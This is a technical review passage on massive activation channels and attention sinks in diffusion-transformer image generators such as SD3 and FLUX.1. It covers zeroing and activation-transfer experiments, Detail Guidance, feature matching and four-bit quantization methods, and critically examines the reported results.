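Later work on language models shows that the choice of replacement can matter a lot. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a model that seemed necessary for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it came from a different input. Zero looked better because it also removed parts of the network that suppressed the prediction.

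*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed weights from a small language model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, and found that replacing them with zero or with the overall mean gave nearly the same result. But the mean of those weights was already tiny compared with the weights being removed, whereas the mean of a massive channel is far from zero. Halfway through denoising, the mean of channel 810 is more than nine standard deviations above zero, and no patch in the sample had a value close to zero.

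The zeroing experiments show that a trained network depends on having a large value in these channels, but not whether it uses the constant part of that value or the differences between patches. Neither Gan and colleagues nor Turri and colleagues tried replacing the massive values with their mean, which would help separate the two. With channel 810 fixed at its mean, SD3 would keep its fine detail if the constant part were enough and lose it if the differences mattered.

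### How a nearly constant channel can show the subject

The differences between patches are small compared with the mean, but they are not small compared with other channels. Gan and colleagues measured channel 810 across the patches of an image at block 6:

| Noise level | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Median of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 72 | 135 | 87.4 | 7.6 | 0.57 |
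| Halfway | 71 | 136 | 89.5 | 9.6 | 0.60 |
| Nearly clean | 70 | 138 | 86.4 | 8.8 | 0.60 |

Halfway through denoising, the massive channel's standard deviation is only 11% of its mean, so its values are nearly constant relative to their size. But that deviation is still 16 times the median value in the hidden state. In maps of the channel, patches with more detail, such as those showing a fox, had slightly higher values than the background.

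These measurements also weaken the earlier claim by Gan and colleagues that massive activations hold little local information. That claim fitted the spread of about 1% in SD3.5, but the later maps show values from about 70 to 180 in the same model. How constant a massive channel looks evidently depends on where and when you measure it.

Pham and colleagues found something similar in the vectors that encode ImageNet classes. The vectors for different classes are more than 99% similar in direction, but the small differences between them are enough for the model to draw a different class from each one.

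The clustering test by Turri and colleagues ignores the part of each channel's value that is the same at every token. They grouped the image tokens by their 12 top channels with k-means, which divides points into groups by distance, and adding 90 to one channel at every token doesn't change the distance between any two tokens. They then rescaled each channel to run from 0 to 1, summed the 12 values at each token, and labelled the group with the higher average as the subject.

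The overlap scores for FLUX.2-klein, about 0.5 for the top channels and 0.2 for the lowest-ranked ones, are mIoU values against masks from the segmentation model BiRefNet. Each score is the average of the overlaps for the subject and for the background.

A mask covering a random half of the patches would score about 0.32 if the subject filled 30% of the image. The top channels therefore do better than chance, but by less than a comparison with 0.2 suggests. The weak channels score below this chance level, which can happen when the labelling rule often mistakes the background for the subject.

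The top channels also gave the best masks in the other four models, but at different depths. The best layer was 11 in FLUX.1-dev, 44 in Qwen-Image and 56 in FLUX.1-schnell. The gap between the two FLUX.1 models is surprising because they have the same number of blocks, but the number of denoising steps may explain it. Turri and colleagues read the hidden states at the last step, when FLUX.1-dev's input was already a nearly clean image. FLUX.1-schnell ran for only one step, so it had to locate the subject in a single pass, starting from pure noise.

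The test is also limited because a channel can reflect the outline of a dog already visible in the input without having helped to create it. The clustering result shows that you can read the subject's rough position from the top channels, but you have to change their values to find out whether the network uses that information.

### Moving activations from one image to another

Turri and colleagues disturbed the massive channels by copying values from one image to another. They started a source image and a target image from the same random noise but gave them different prompts. While the model generated the target, they replaced its top k channels with those from the source, at selected layers and at every step. This is gentler than zeroing because the replacement values come from normal operation of the same network. In the image stream, they copied values only at the patches where clustering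 had located the source's subject.

The experiment used 3,515 pairs of prompts. The best results came from the middle layers with k = 1,024 (k = 512 for SANA1.5) and no transfer between text tokens. DINO-I measures the similarity between two images using the vision model DINOv2. The score for how much of both images remained was the result's DINO-I similarity to the source multiplied by its DINO-I similarity to the target, so a high score requires some resemblance to both.

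In FLUX.1-schnell, transferring activations produced merged images that were 42.4% similar to the source and 47.5% similar to the target, for a joint score of 20.1. Averaging the two images' hidden states at the middle layers, restricted by the same kind of mask, scored 9.3. Averaging the compressed images themselves scored 18.5 in this model but no more than 5.4 in the other four. When Turri and colleagues limited this averaging to the first denoising step, however, it scored 20.4 in FLUX.1-dev, slightly above the 19.2 for transferring activations.

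Without the mask, the result was at least 96% similar to the source in every model, so the copied channels had replaced almost the whole target image.

The transfer also worked with 150 photographs of real subjects. For this test, Turri and colleagues used TokenVerse, an existing method which learns adjustments that make the generator reproduce a given photograph. TokenVerse normally carries the subject into a new scene through the text tokens, but copying the top channels of the image tokens preserved the subject better. In FLUX.1-dev, copying these channels raised similarity to the reconstructed subject from 67.0 to 85.9 but lowered the match with the new prompt from 82.5 to 75.3. In a user study, people judged the subject more faithful with the copied channels in 57% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the model.

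So the transfer is useful, but it isn't good evidence about massive channels. In FLUX.1, setting k = 1,024 copies a third of all the channels, and only two of those pass the 100-times test. Turri and colleagues also repeated the transfer with the lowest-ranked 1,024 channels and with 1,024 random ones. The table gives the joint DINO-I scores, with the subject mask in place each time.

| Model | Top 1,024 | Lowest 1,024 | Random 1,024 |
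|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

Qwen-Image is the only model where copying the top channels from one image to another carries the subject over clearly better than copying other channels. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, it makes almost no difference which channels you copy. In most of these models, the lowest-ranked channels can carry a subject about as well as the top ones, even though zeroing the lowest-ranked channels does little harm. Information about the subject seems to be spread across many channels, with copies or near-copies in several places.

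The two methods also gave different results for the text tokens. Zeroing the text tokens' top channels made the image match the prompt less well, by about as much as zeroing the image tokens' top channels did, but copying the text tokens' top channels from another prompt had little effect.

Turri and colleagues also found that copying only a few top channels left the result close to the target image. Copying fewer channels of any kind would change the image less, and they copied at selected layers but zeroed at all of them, so the comparison with zeroing is rough. Still, if the few largest channels carried most of the prompt's meaning, copying them should have pulled the image strongly towards the source, and it didn't. This favours Gan and colleagues on the question of meaning, but it doesn't show whether the massive channels supply fine detail themselves or only the scale that the rest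 of the network needs to produce it.

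## What is gained by normalising, protecting or exploiting massive channels?

A trained generator depends on its massive channels, but they cause problems when people use the network to analyse images or run it on cheaper hardware. Researchers have found remedies for both, and most need no retraining. One group has also used the network's dependence on these channels to sharpen the images it generates.

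### Matching points between images

You can use a diffusion transformer to match a cat's left ear in one photograph to the left ear in another. You run both photographs through the model, take the hidden state vector of the patch on the first ear, and find the patch in the second photograph whose vector points in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

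Suppose every patch has the value 44 in one channel. In two unrelated patches, the remaining channels form vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other. The similarity of the full vectors is

44² / (44² + 10²) = 1,936 / 2,036 ≈ 0.95

Without the shared channel it would be 0, so two patches with nothing in common look almost identical.

This squeezed scale can cause wrong matches only when the remainders differ in length. If every remainder has length 10, the correct patch still has the higher similarity, at 1 compared with 0.95 for the unrelated patch. But if the correct patch's remainder points in exactly the right direction and is three times as long, its similarity drops to 0.93, and the unrelated patch is chosen instead.

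In May 2025, Gan and colleagues proposed a remedy called DiTF (Diffusion Transformer Feature), which needs no training:

1. Compress the photograph, add some noise and run it through the network up to a chosen block.
2. Pass each patch's hidden state through that block's own AdaLN step, which normalises it and applies the scale γ and shift β.
3. Set any channels that are still unusually large to zero, and compare the patches by cosine similarity.

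Layer normalisation alone would leave the massive channel almost as dominant as before, because it divides all of a token's channels by the same number. The improvement has to come from γ and β, which differ between channels, so a suitable γ can shrink the massive channel and a suitable β can cancel its constant part.

Gan and colleagues tested the recipe on SPair-71k, a set of photograph pairs with matching points marked, and on AP-10K, a similar set of animal pictures. A match counts as correct if it misses the true point by no more than about a tenth of the object's size. The table gives the percentage of correct matches with FLUX.1, and the AP-10K figures are for pairs of the same species.

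| Features | SPair-71k | AP-10K |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| After AdaLN | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| After AdaLN and discarding channels | 67.1 | 62.2 |

AdaLN accounts for nearly all the gain. Elsewhere the paper reports 63.6% on SPair-71k for what looks like the same AdaLN step, so discarding channels adds somewhere between 2 and 4 points.

The full recipe reached 64.6% with SD3.5, compared with 57.7% for DIFT, an earlier method that uses the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Because the two methods use different generators, we can't tell from this comparison how much the treatment of massive channels contributed. The gain within FLUX.1 is better evidence of that contribution. FLUX.1 remained worse than DIFT on trains and television sets.

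AdaLN probably does more than remove a shared direction. Gan and colleagues also trained an output layer on FLUX.1's features to label every part of a picture, and AdaLN raised the average overlap with the correct labels from 44.8% to 54.8%. A trained layer can learn to ignore a constant channel, so the ten-point gain suggests that AdaLN also rebalances the ordinary channels usefully. The matching experiment discards channels only after AdaLN, so it doesn't show how much deleting channels 154 and 1446 from the raw features would have helped.

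In July 2026, Gan and colleagues restored the massive channels by attaching each one to the AdaLN features as an extra map, rescaled across the patches so that it shows only where the channel is relatively high or low. On SPair-71k this scored 64.7%, against 64.0% for DiTF (both averaged per image, which gives lower figures than the per-point scores above). But AdaLN features without the maps scored 64.4%, so the maps added only 0.3 points. The maps helped more with estimating depth in indoor scenes, where they cut the error from 0.231 to 0.220. The massive channels seem to hold some information about the layout of a scene, but little information useful for matching points that the other channels don't already hold.

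### Steering away from a damaged copy

Zeroing SD3's massive channel at one block costs the image fine detail and leaves most of its content alone. In October 2025, Gan and colleagues turned this into Detail Guidance, which uses the damaged model as an example to avoid. At every denoising step they compute the normal prediction D and the prediction Dₘ of a copy with its massive channels zeroed, and exaggerate the difference:

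guided prediction = D + w · (D − Dₘ)

If the normal model predicts 1.0 somewhere and the damaged copy predicts 0.8, then w = 1 gives 1.2. Classifier-free guidance has the same form, so the two combine easily:

D + λ · (D − D without prompt) + w · (D − Dₘ)

When used alone, Detail Guidance is set to w = 1 in SD3, with the same channel and block as in the zeroing experiment. In SD3.5 and FLUX.1, it is set to w = 4 and zeroes the massive channels at blocks 20 and 22. The table compares scores with and without it on Pick-a-Pic prompts. BLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

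| Model | Other guidance | HPSv2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | BLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | none | 21.84 → 28.65 | 5.58 → 6.01 | 66.74 → 76.52 |
| SD3.5 | none | 23.65 → 29.23 | 5.94 → 6.16 | 70.09 → 83.66 |
| FLUX.1 | none | 19.33 → 27.88 | 5.50 → 6.13 | 57.60 → 80.55 |
| SD3 | classifier-free | 28.23 → 29.87 | 5.80 → 6.03 | 87.01 → 86.32 |
| SD3.5 | classifier-free | 29.9 → 30.7 | 6.01 → 6.18 | 92.62 → 91.61 |
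| FLUX.1 | classifier-free | 29.16 → 29.25 | 5.96 → 6.12 | 87.76 → 86.23 |

The lower half matters more in practice, since people normally run these models with classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the gains are small and the images match the prompt slightly less well. The combined runs also used weaker guidance than the baselines (λ = 3 instead of 4, or 3.5 for FLUX.1), which may explain some of the change, including the worse prompt match. Twenty annotators who compared 100 pairs of images for each model still preferred the combination, most clearly on detail and colour.

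The upper half fits poorly with the idea that the damaged copy lacks only detail. FLUX.1's BLIPScore rose by 23 points, a large improvement in image content. Autoguidance, an earlier method, improved images by steering away from a smaller or less trained version of the same model. The copy with zeroed channels may partly work the same way, as a generally worse model to steer away from.

Detail Guidance also reduced the variety of the generated images. On the class-conditional DiT-XL, it improved FID from 9.52 to 5.77, but recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generator covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

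### The July 2026 version

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* changes how the damaged copy is made. Instead of zeroing the massive channels at every step, Gan and colleagues multiply them by

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(t − 0.5)))

where t runs from 1 at the noisiest step to 0 at the cleanest. The copy therefore keeps 99.8% of the massive values at the start, half of them midway and 0.2% at the end.

It is unclear whether this schedule helps. In an ablation on SD3 without classifier-free guidance, HPSv2.1 was 27.16 with constant suppression and 28.65 with the schedule. But the October paper had already reported 28.65 with constant zeroing, and the two papers give identical scores for all the runs in the table above, despite the change of method. Unless the ablation used a milder form of constant suppression, the two papers' results for it conflict. Results on a separate set of prompts give some support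 to the new version. Detail Guidance alone scored 30.14 in October, just below classifier-free guidance at 30.24, but in July it scored 30.95, above classifier-free guidance at 30.48.

In the same ablation, steering away from a copy with randomly chosen channels suppressed raised HPSv2.1 only from 21.84 to 23.42. Gan and colleagues took this as evidence that the choice of massive channels matters. But this control is as weak as the similar one in the zeroing experiments, because suppressing a few ordinary channels barely changes the prediction and so leaves little to steer away from.

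The new version is also cheaper. The normal model and the damaged copy do exactly the same work up to the block where the suppression happens, so only the remaining blocks need to run twice. In SD3.5 that means 18 of 38 blocks, or 47% extra computation. Gan and colleagues timed the generation of a 1024 × 1024 image, in seconds:

| Model | No guidance | Detail Guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
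|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| SD3.5 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| FLUX.1 | 16.2 | 24.8 | 36.0 |

However, Detail Guidance needs as much memory as classifier-free guidance. Using both adds a partial forward pass to the usual two.

The July paper extends the method to more generators. Adding it to classifier-free guidance raised HPSv2.1 from 30.42 to 31.06 in FLUX.2, from 29.99 to 30.74 in PixArt-α and from 30.13 to 30.52 in SANA. On VBench, a test of video quality, Wan's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 80.29 with classifier-free guidance, 81.02 with Detail Guidance instead and 81.16 with both. The 14-billion-parameter model gained even less, rising from 82.65 with classifier-free guidance to 82.93 with Detail Guidance and 83.05 with both.

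On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the properties described in the prompt, SD3 scored 53.61 for colour with classifier-free guidance and 58.62 with Detail Guidance alone. Matching colours to objects is a matter of content, so this is another sign that Detail Guidance improves more than fine detail. Register Guidance applies a similar idea to register tokens.

### Fitting a huge value into four bits

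Storing a model's weights in four bits instead of sixteen saves a lot of memory, but it doesn't make a diffusion transformer much faster. These models spend most of their time calculating, and chips multiply faster only if both numbers use few bits. The activations, which are the inputs to each layer, therefore have to fit into four bits as well.

*SVDQuant* (2024), the usual baseline for this work, gives the standard rounding rule. With signed four-bit integers, the available levels run from −7 to 7:

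step = largest magnitude / 7, stored value = round(value / step)

An invented token with the values (42, 2, −1, 1) has a step of 6, so it is stored as (7, 0, 0, 0) and comes back as (42, 0, 0, 0), losing the three smaller values. Without the 42, the step would be 0.29 and those three values would come back as about 2, −1.1 and 1.1.

You could choose a smaller step and cut off whatever doesn't fit. According to *Timestep-Aware SVDQuant-GPTQ for W4A4 Quantization of Wan2.2-I2V* (2026), a narrow range cuts off the large values, but a wide one leaves too few levels for the normal ones. Cutting 42 down to 2 would nearly delete the massive channel, and deleting it harms the image. The better remedies change the numbers before rounding in a way the next layer can undo.

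| Treatment | Values before rounding | Values recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42, 2, −1, 1 | 42, 0, 0, 0 |
| Divide the first channel by 21 | 2, 2, −1, 1 | 42, 2, −1.1, 1.1 |
| Rotate | 22, 19, 22, 21 | 42.4, 1.6, −1.6, 1.6 |

Scaling looks best here, but the weights that multiply the first channel must become 21 times larger to compensate. Those weights also have only four bits, so scaling moves the problem to them. Yang and colleagues tested PixArt-α with four-bit weights and activations. The FID between its images and those of the full-precision model was 376 with scaling alone, 121 with a standard rotation and 62 with their own method, LRQ-DiT. LRQ-DiT uses a more elaborate rotation in the roughly 5% of layers with very large outliers, and also rounds the weights differently. Plain scaling worked much better on FLUX.1, whose outliers are less pronounced.

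### Splitting off the difficult part

*SVDQuant* starts with scaling and then deals with the enlarged weights. It splits the weight matrix into two parts:

W = L₁L₂ + R

L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices, typically with an inner dimension (rank) of 16 or 32, kept in 16-bit precision. The remainder R has a much smaller range and is stored in four bits. This split suits massive channels well because scaling one channel enlarges one row of W, and a single large row is a rank-1 matrix, which L₁ and L₂ can store almost exactly.

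For FLUX.1, the method reduced memory use by a factor of 3.5. On a laptop graphics card with 16 GB of memory, it ran three times as fast as a version with only the weights in four bits. The extra branch needs little arithmetic, but running it separately made the operation take 57% longer, because the chip had to move the same data twice. The published speed depends on software that merges the two branches. *Deflating the Hessian* (2026) tries to shrink the extra branch to rank 4.

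It is also possible to split the channel itself. In the invented token, 21 channels of 2 could replace the single 42, each with a copy of the original weights, but this makes the matrices larger. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *TaQ-DiT*, considered this and chose fixed scaling factors instead. They also subtract a constant v from each channel before rounding and add its effect back through the layer's bias:

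xW + b = (x − v)W + (vW + b)

If a channel is always between 43 and 45, subtracting 44 leaves only values between −1 and 1 to store. This makes subtraction attractive for massive channels that are nearly constant, although their values drift with the noise level, so a fixed offset v can only match them roughly. Liu and colleagues applied it to other outliers, inside the feed-forward network. With four-bit weights and eight-bit activations, their full method gave the original diffusion transformer an FID of 6.66, compared with 7.75 for PTQ4DiT and 5.00 at full precision.

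### Rotating, and the cost of AdaLN

A rotation mixes the channels so that each new channel carries a share of the large value. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 before normalisation. It reduces a single dominant value by about the square root of the number of channels. With PixArt's 1,152 channels, that is a factor of 34, which would reduce the peak of 245 that Yang and colleagues measured to about 7.

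In language models, engineers can merge the rotation into the neighbouring weights in advance, so it adds no computation when the model runs. AdaLN prevents this in diffusion transformers because its scale and shift sit between the layers and change with the timestep. The rotation must therefore run at every layer in every denoising step. *SVDQuant* ruled out rotation for this reason, but two later methods reduce the computation enough to make it practical by mixing channels only within small groups.

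In *ConvRot*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) found a layer near the end of FLUX.1-dev where an ordinary Hadamard rotation raised the largest value from 14.48 to 106.19. In such layers, some tokens have large values in many channels at once. The first column of an ordinary Hadamard matrix is all +1, so the rotation adds these values into a single channel, turning (10, 10, 10, 10) into (20, 0, 0, 0). Huang and colleagues instead used matrices whose column sums all have the same magnitude, which leave (10, 10, 10, 10) unchanged. This reduced the largest value in the same layer to 9.26. The complete method made FLUX.1-dev 2.26 times as fast and cut its memory use by a factor of about four, without a 16-bit branch.

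*KroQuant* (Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) learns the mixing from sample data instead of fixing it in advance. Each group of 32 channels gets its own small matrix built from only 15 adjustable numbers. On PixArt-Σ, with the same low-rank branch added to both methods, replacing scaling with learned mixing reduced the LPIPS distance from the full-precision images from 0.381 to 0.347. *SVDQuant* scored 0.433. The mixing step also ran up to 14% faster than scaling on the chip used.

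All these methods add operations to the finished model. *JustQuant* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by training the low-precision network to imitate the original. The network first learns to reproduce single blocks, then pairs, then longer stretches, and finally the whole model. In an extreme test on DiT-XL, with four-bit activations and only three possible values for each weight, this improved FID from 5.57 to 3.30. A 12-billion-parameter model of the FLUX family came close to its 16-bit quality after 18 hours of training on four high-end graphics cards. So a network can learn to work with coarsely rounded activations without special treatment of its outliers, but this requires additional training.

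## Which tokens become attention sinks in image generators?

In Stable Diffusion 3, the token that draws the most attention is almost always a text token. Text tokens also dominate in Z-Image, another joint-attention generator. But in FLUX.1, 40% to 50% of the strongest sinks are image patches, including one in a corner of the picture. The two main studies report the sinks' positions but not which text tokens occupy them, so these tokens could be words, start or end markers, or padding.

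### What counts as a lot of attention

To measure how strong a layer's sinks are, Wu and Summa take the largest incoming attention mass mⱼ in each head and average it over the layer's H heads:

MaxMass = (1/H) · Σₕ maxⱼ mⱼ

To judge whether a value is high, you need N, the number of tokens. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels gives a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096 image tokens, a count that *SFA* (2026) gives for the closely related SD3.5 Medium. SD3's text tokens come from two CLIP encoders and from T5-XXL, a larger language model, according to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025). The two CLIP encoders share 77 tokens, because SD3 joins their vectors end to end. T5 supplies 256 more by default, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library. Padding fills the places that a short prompt leaves empty,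 so the total is the same for every prompt:

4,096 + 77 + 256 = 4,429

If every token spread its attention evenly across all 4,429 tokens, each would receive about 0.023%. At layer 12 of SD3, Wu and Summa measured an average maximum share of 9.5%, about 420 times as much. Random variation would also put some token above average, but hardly by a factor of hundreds.

### The sinks of Stable Diffusion 3

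Wu and Summa measured three of SD3's 24 layers on the 553 GenEval prompts.

| Layer | Largest incoming mass | Multiple of even share | Entropy | Top-five share, noisy → nearly clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9% | 84 | 6.5–7.0 | 11% → 24% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 420 | 4.0–4.5 | 31% → 42% |
| 18 | 5.1% | 226 | 5.0–6.5 | 19% → 29% |

Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. Even attention over 4,429 tokens has an entropy of 8.4. An entropy of 4.0 to 4.5 equals that of even attention over 55 to 90 tokens, and an entropy of 6.5 to 7.0 equals that of even attention over about 670 to 1,100.

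The largest mass peaks while the image is noisy and falls as it gets cleaner, yet the top-five share rises. At layer 6, the five largest incoming masses could add up to at most 5 × 1.9% = 9.5%, far short of the 24% top-five share. That share is therefore probably calculated per query, by adding up the five largest weights in each row of the attention matrix and then averaging over the rows. If so, each token concentrates its attention more as the image gets cleaner, but different tokens concentrate on different targets, so no single token receives as much.

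Wu and Summa sorted 48,000 recorded sinks by type and found that 47,999 were text tokens. Text makes up 7.5% of the sequence, so picking 48,000 tokens at random would have given about 3,600 text tokens. Different heads often had the same text token as their sink.

### Why "not at index 0" says little about the start of the text

The top sink in SD3 was at index 0, the first position in the sequence, less than 0.2% of the time. Wu and Summa contrast this with language models, where the first token is usually the sink. But the comparison depends on the order of the tokens, and the standard SD3 software puts the image first:

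| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–4095 | image patches, row by row from the top left |
| 4096–4172 | CLIP text tokens, beginning with a start marker |
| 4173–4428 | T5 text tokens |

In SD3, index 0 is the top-left patch of the image. The counterpart of a language model's first token is CLIP's start marker, at position 4096. Wu and Summa found the top sinks between roughly positions 4016 and 4231, so SD3 could have the same kind of sink as a language model.

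The start marker is a plausible attention sink in older image generators. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024), Ren, Li and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which image features attend only to the CLIP tokens. With ordinary prompts, the start marker received more than 80% of the attention at every denoising step. When the model reproduced an image it had memorised from its training data, much of that attention moved to other tokens. *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also describes the start marker as the token with the most attention, and excludes it when computing attention maps.

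CLIP reads text from left to right, so its start marker can't contain information about the prompt that follows. The image generator therefore receives the same vector for this marker every time. Attention heads in language models use constant vectors like this as sinks.

The range also contains other candidates. Its upper end, position 4231, is the 59th T5 token, which is padding because GenEval prompts are much shorter than that. The range also includes the words of the prompt, once from each encoder, and CLIP's padding. Its lower end, 4016, is in the second-last row of the picture, 80 places before the text begins. That bound is probably approximate, since all but one of the 48,000 sinks were text tokens. Wu and Summa left identifying the tokens to future work. Recording how often position 4096 ranks first would answer part of the question.

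While checking that their method worked, Wu and Summa recorded that the top-left patch (index 0) also received about 4.4% of the attention, nearly 200 times an even share. The patch almost never receives the most attention in a head, but if this figure is right, it is a strong second to a text token in many heads, which counting only the top token in each head would miss.

### FLUX.1, Z-Image and Infinity-2B

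Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, compared FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image with Infinity-2B, a transformer that generates images without diffusion. They used 1,618 prompts from GenEval and DPG-Bench. In their analysis, a sink must be among the k tokens with the largest incoming mass in a head, and its mass must exceed τ times the average. They set τ to 10 for the two diffusion models and 100 for Infinity-2B. For a given position c they then calculate

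ρₖ(c) = heads in which c is one of the top k sinks / all heads

with heads from every layer counted together. The table gives this ratio for k = 1 and k = 5.

| Model | Position | What is there | Top sink | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0 | first text token | 0.32% | 0.56% |
| FLUX.1 | 7 | eighth text token | 12.95% | 32.26% |
| FLUX.1 | 511 | last text token | 6.05% | 23.06% |
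| FLUX.1 | 4544 | bottom-left patch | 3.04% | 18.33% |
| Z-Image | 0 | top-left patch | 0.47% | 0.65% |
| Z-Image | 4096 | first text token | 10.89% | 21.31% |
| Z-Image | 4109 | fourteenth text token | 11.62% | 32.49% |
| Infinity-2B | 0 | one token for the whole picture | 37.52% | 100.00% |

FLUX.1 puts its 512 text tokens before the image, and Z-Image puts them after it. Li and colleagues conclude that neither model follows the first-token pattern of language models, since position 0 is rarely a sink in either. This is reasonable for FLUX.1, where position 0 is a text token, but less so for Z-Image, where position 0 is an image patch, as in SD3. The first text token in Z-Image, at position 4096, is the top sink in more than a tenth of the heads. Li and colleagues classify it as a token at the boundary between image and text, but it is also where the text starts, so its position doesn't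 show which of these makes it a sink.

In FLUX.1 the boundary token is the last of 512 text tokens, and few prompts fill them all, so it is nearly always padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) had already found that many padding tokens in FLUX receive a lot of attention from the main objects in the picture, though a long stretch in the middle receives little. In Stable Diffusion XL, which uses cross-attention, only the prompt's words and the end marker received much attention. The sink at position 511 may therefore have more to do with padding than with the boundary. Attention without a mask treats all positions alike apart from their position encodings, so being next to the image in the sequence doesn't automatically make a token attract more attention.

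The corner sink in FLUX.1 is the first patch of the bottom row. It is at position 4544, after 512 text tokens and 4,032 patches, which fill exactly 63 rows of 64. Li and colleagues also plotted average attention by position and found a peak at Z-Image's top-left patch. That patch is among the top five sinks in only 0.65% of heads, so a few heads must be giving it a great deal of attention. A few heads can't explain the 4.4% average attention that index 0 receives in SD3. Index 0 is the top sink in only 0.2% of heads, and even if those heads gave it all their attention, they would contribute only 0.2 percentage points.

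In about 22% of FLUX.1's heads, the top sink is at one of the three prominent positions. In the rest, it is at another position, or no token passes the threshold.

Infinity-2B is much closer to a language model. It builds an image at 13 scales, from coarse to fine, and each scale can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The first scale is a single token for the whole image. This token is among the top five sinks in every head, even though the sink threshold is ten times as strict as for the diffusion models. It is both the first token and the only global one, so the comparison doesn't show which property makes it a sink.

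### A few heads, at different depths

To compare heads, Li and colleagues average the incoming mass of each token over prompts and denoising steps, then calculate the sink concentration

κ = maxⱼ m̄ⱼ / Σⱼ m̄ⱼ

where m̄ⱼ is that average. In a diffusion transformer the masses already sum to one, so κ is simply the largest of them. The division matters for Infinity-2B. There, later tokens can't be seen by earlier ones, so Li and colleagues average each token's attention only over the queries that could have attended to it. Otherwise the first token would score highly just for being visible to everyone.

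About 3% to 5% of heads in each model are sink heads. In FLUX.1 they are most common in layers 39 to 47 of 57, after the network stops using separate weights for text and image. In Z-Image a single head in layer 2 stands out, and in Infinity-2B the sink heads cluster around layers 27 to 30. SD3's largest masses were at layer 12, halfway through the network, but Wu and Summa measured only three layers, so the peak could be in another layer.

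The 9.5% at that layer is an average over 24 heads. Every head might give about 9.5% of its attention to one token, or two heads might give all of theirs while each of the other 22 gives no token more than 1.3%. The second pattern would match the sparse sink heads in FLUX.1 and Z-Image. Publishing the values for individual heads would show which pattern is right.

### The same heads, but not always the same positions

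Each head's κ was nearly the same on GenEval's short prompts as on DPG-Bench's long, detailed ones, with correlations across heads of 0.988 in FLUX.1, 0.983 in Z-Image and 0.999 in Infinity-2B. Whether a head is a sink head therefore depends mostly on the trained network rather than the prompt.

For each head, Li and colleagues measured how much the position of the top sink varied from prompt to prompt, on a scale where 0 means it never moved. They counted a head as variable if it scored at least 0.5.

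| Model | Variable heads, GenEval | Variable heads, DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| Z-Image | 2.7% | 49.4% |
| Infinity-2B | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Li and colleagues don't attribute the jump to any one difference between the prompt sets. One possible explanation is that the sink's position depends on where the prompt ends. A typical GenEval prompt, such as "a photo of a bench", ends at or just before position 7 in FLUX.1. If the sink were the end marker or the first padding token, it would stay near position 7 for GenEval and vary with prompt length for DPG-Bench. Aligning the prompts by their last word instead of their first would test this.

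### From text towards the image

As denoising proceeds, the sinks in both diffusion models shift from text tokens towards image patches. The table shows the share of top sinks that were image patches at each stage.

| Model | Noisy | Middle | Nearly clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 41.2% | 45.3% | 50.5% |
| Z-Image | 7.5% | 9.7% | 12.7% |

The shift is gradual. From one step to the next, the top sink stayed in place 79% of the time in FLUX.1 and 76% in Z-Image. Over a whole stage, the figures were 61% and 54%. Even at the end, patches make up a smaller share of the sinks than of all tokens, where their share is about 89% in FLUX.1.

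Infinity-2B's sinks also moved towards finer scales, from 81% to 90% on a similar measure. This is less surprising, since each new scale adds more fine-scale tokens that could become sinks.

Ren and colleagues found that the start marker's share of attention in Stable Diffusion 1.4 increased during denoising, whereas the largest attention mass in SD3 decreases. The difference may arise because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses cross-attention and SD3 uses joint attention. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model needs little information from the text once the main shapes are in place. In cross-attention, the weights must sum to one over the text tokens, so the unneeded attention can go only to another text token, such as the start marker, while in joint attention it can go to image patches. This explanation would also fit the shift in FLUX.1 and Z-Image, but nobody has tested it.

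### How the measure changes the answer

Averaging over all queries gives text tokens an advantage, as Wu and Summa acknowledge. In SD3, 92.5% of the queries come from image patches. If every image patch gives 10% of its attention to one text token, that token gains a mass of 9.2%. If every text token gives 10% to one image patch, the patch gains only 0.75%.

Local attention also keeps a patch's mass low. A patch that receives 30% of the attention from each of 50 neighbours is very important to that part of the picture, but averaged over all queries, its mass from them is only 0.34%. To get a large mass, a patch needs attention from all over the image. Wu and Summa treat this imbalance as a property of the architecture, but it can't explain why SD3 has almost no image sinks while FLUX.1 has many, because both measurements averaged over all queries.

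A fairer comparison would average over text queries and image queries separately. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) splits the attention matrix into four parts, by whether the query and the key are text or image, and mainly uses the part in which image queries attend to text tokens. That is a good way to study how the prompt affects the image, but it can't be used to find sinks among the image patches.

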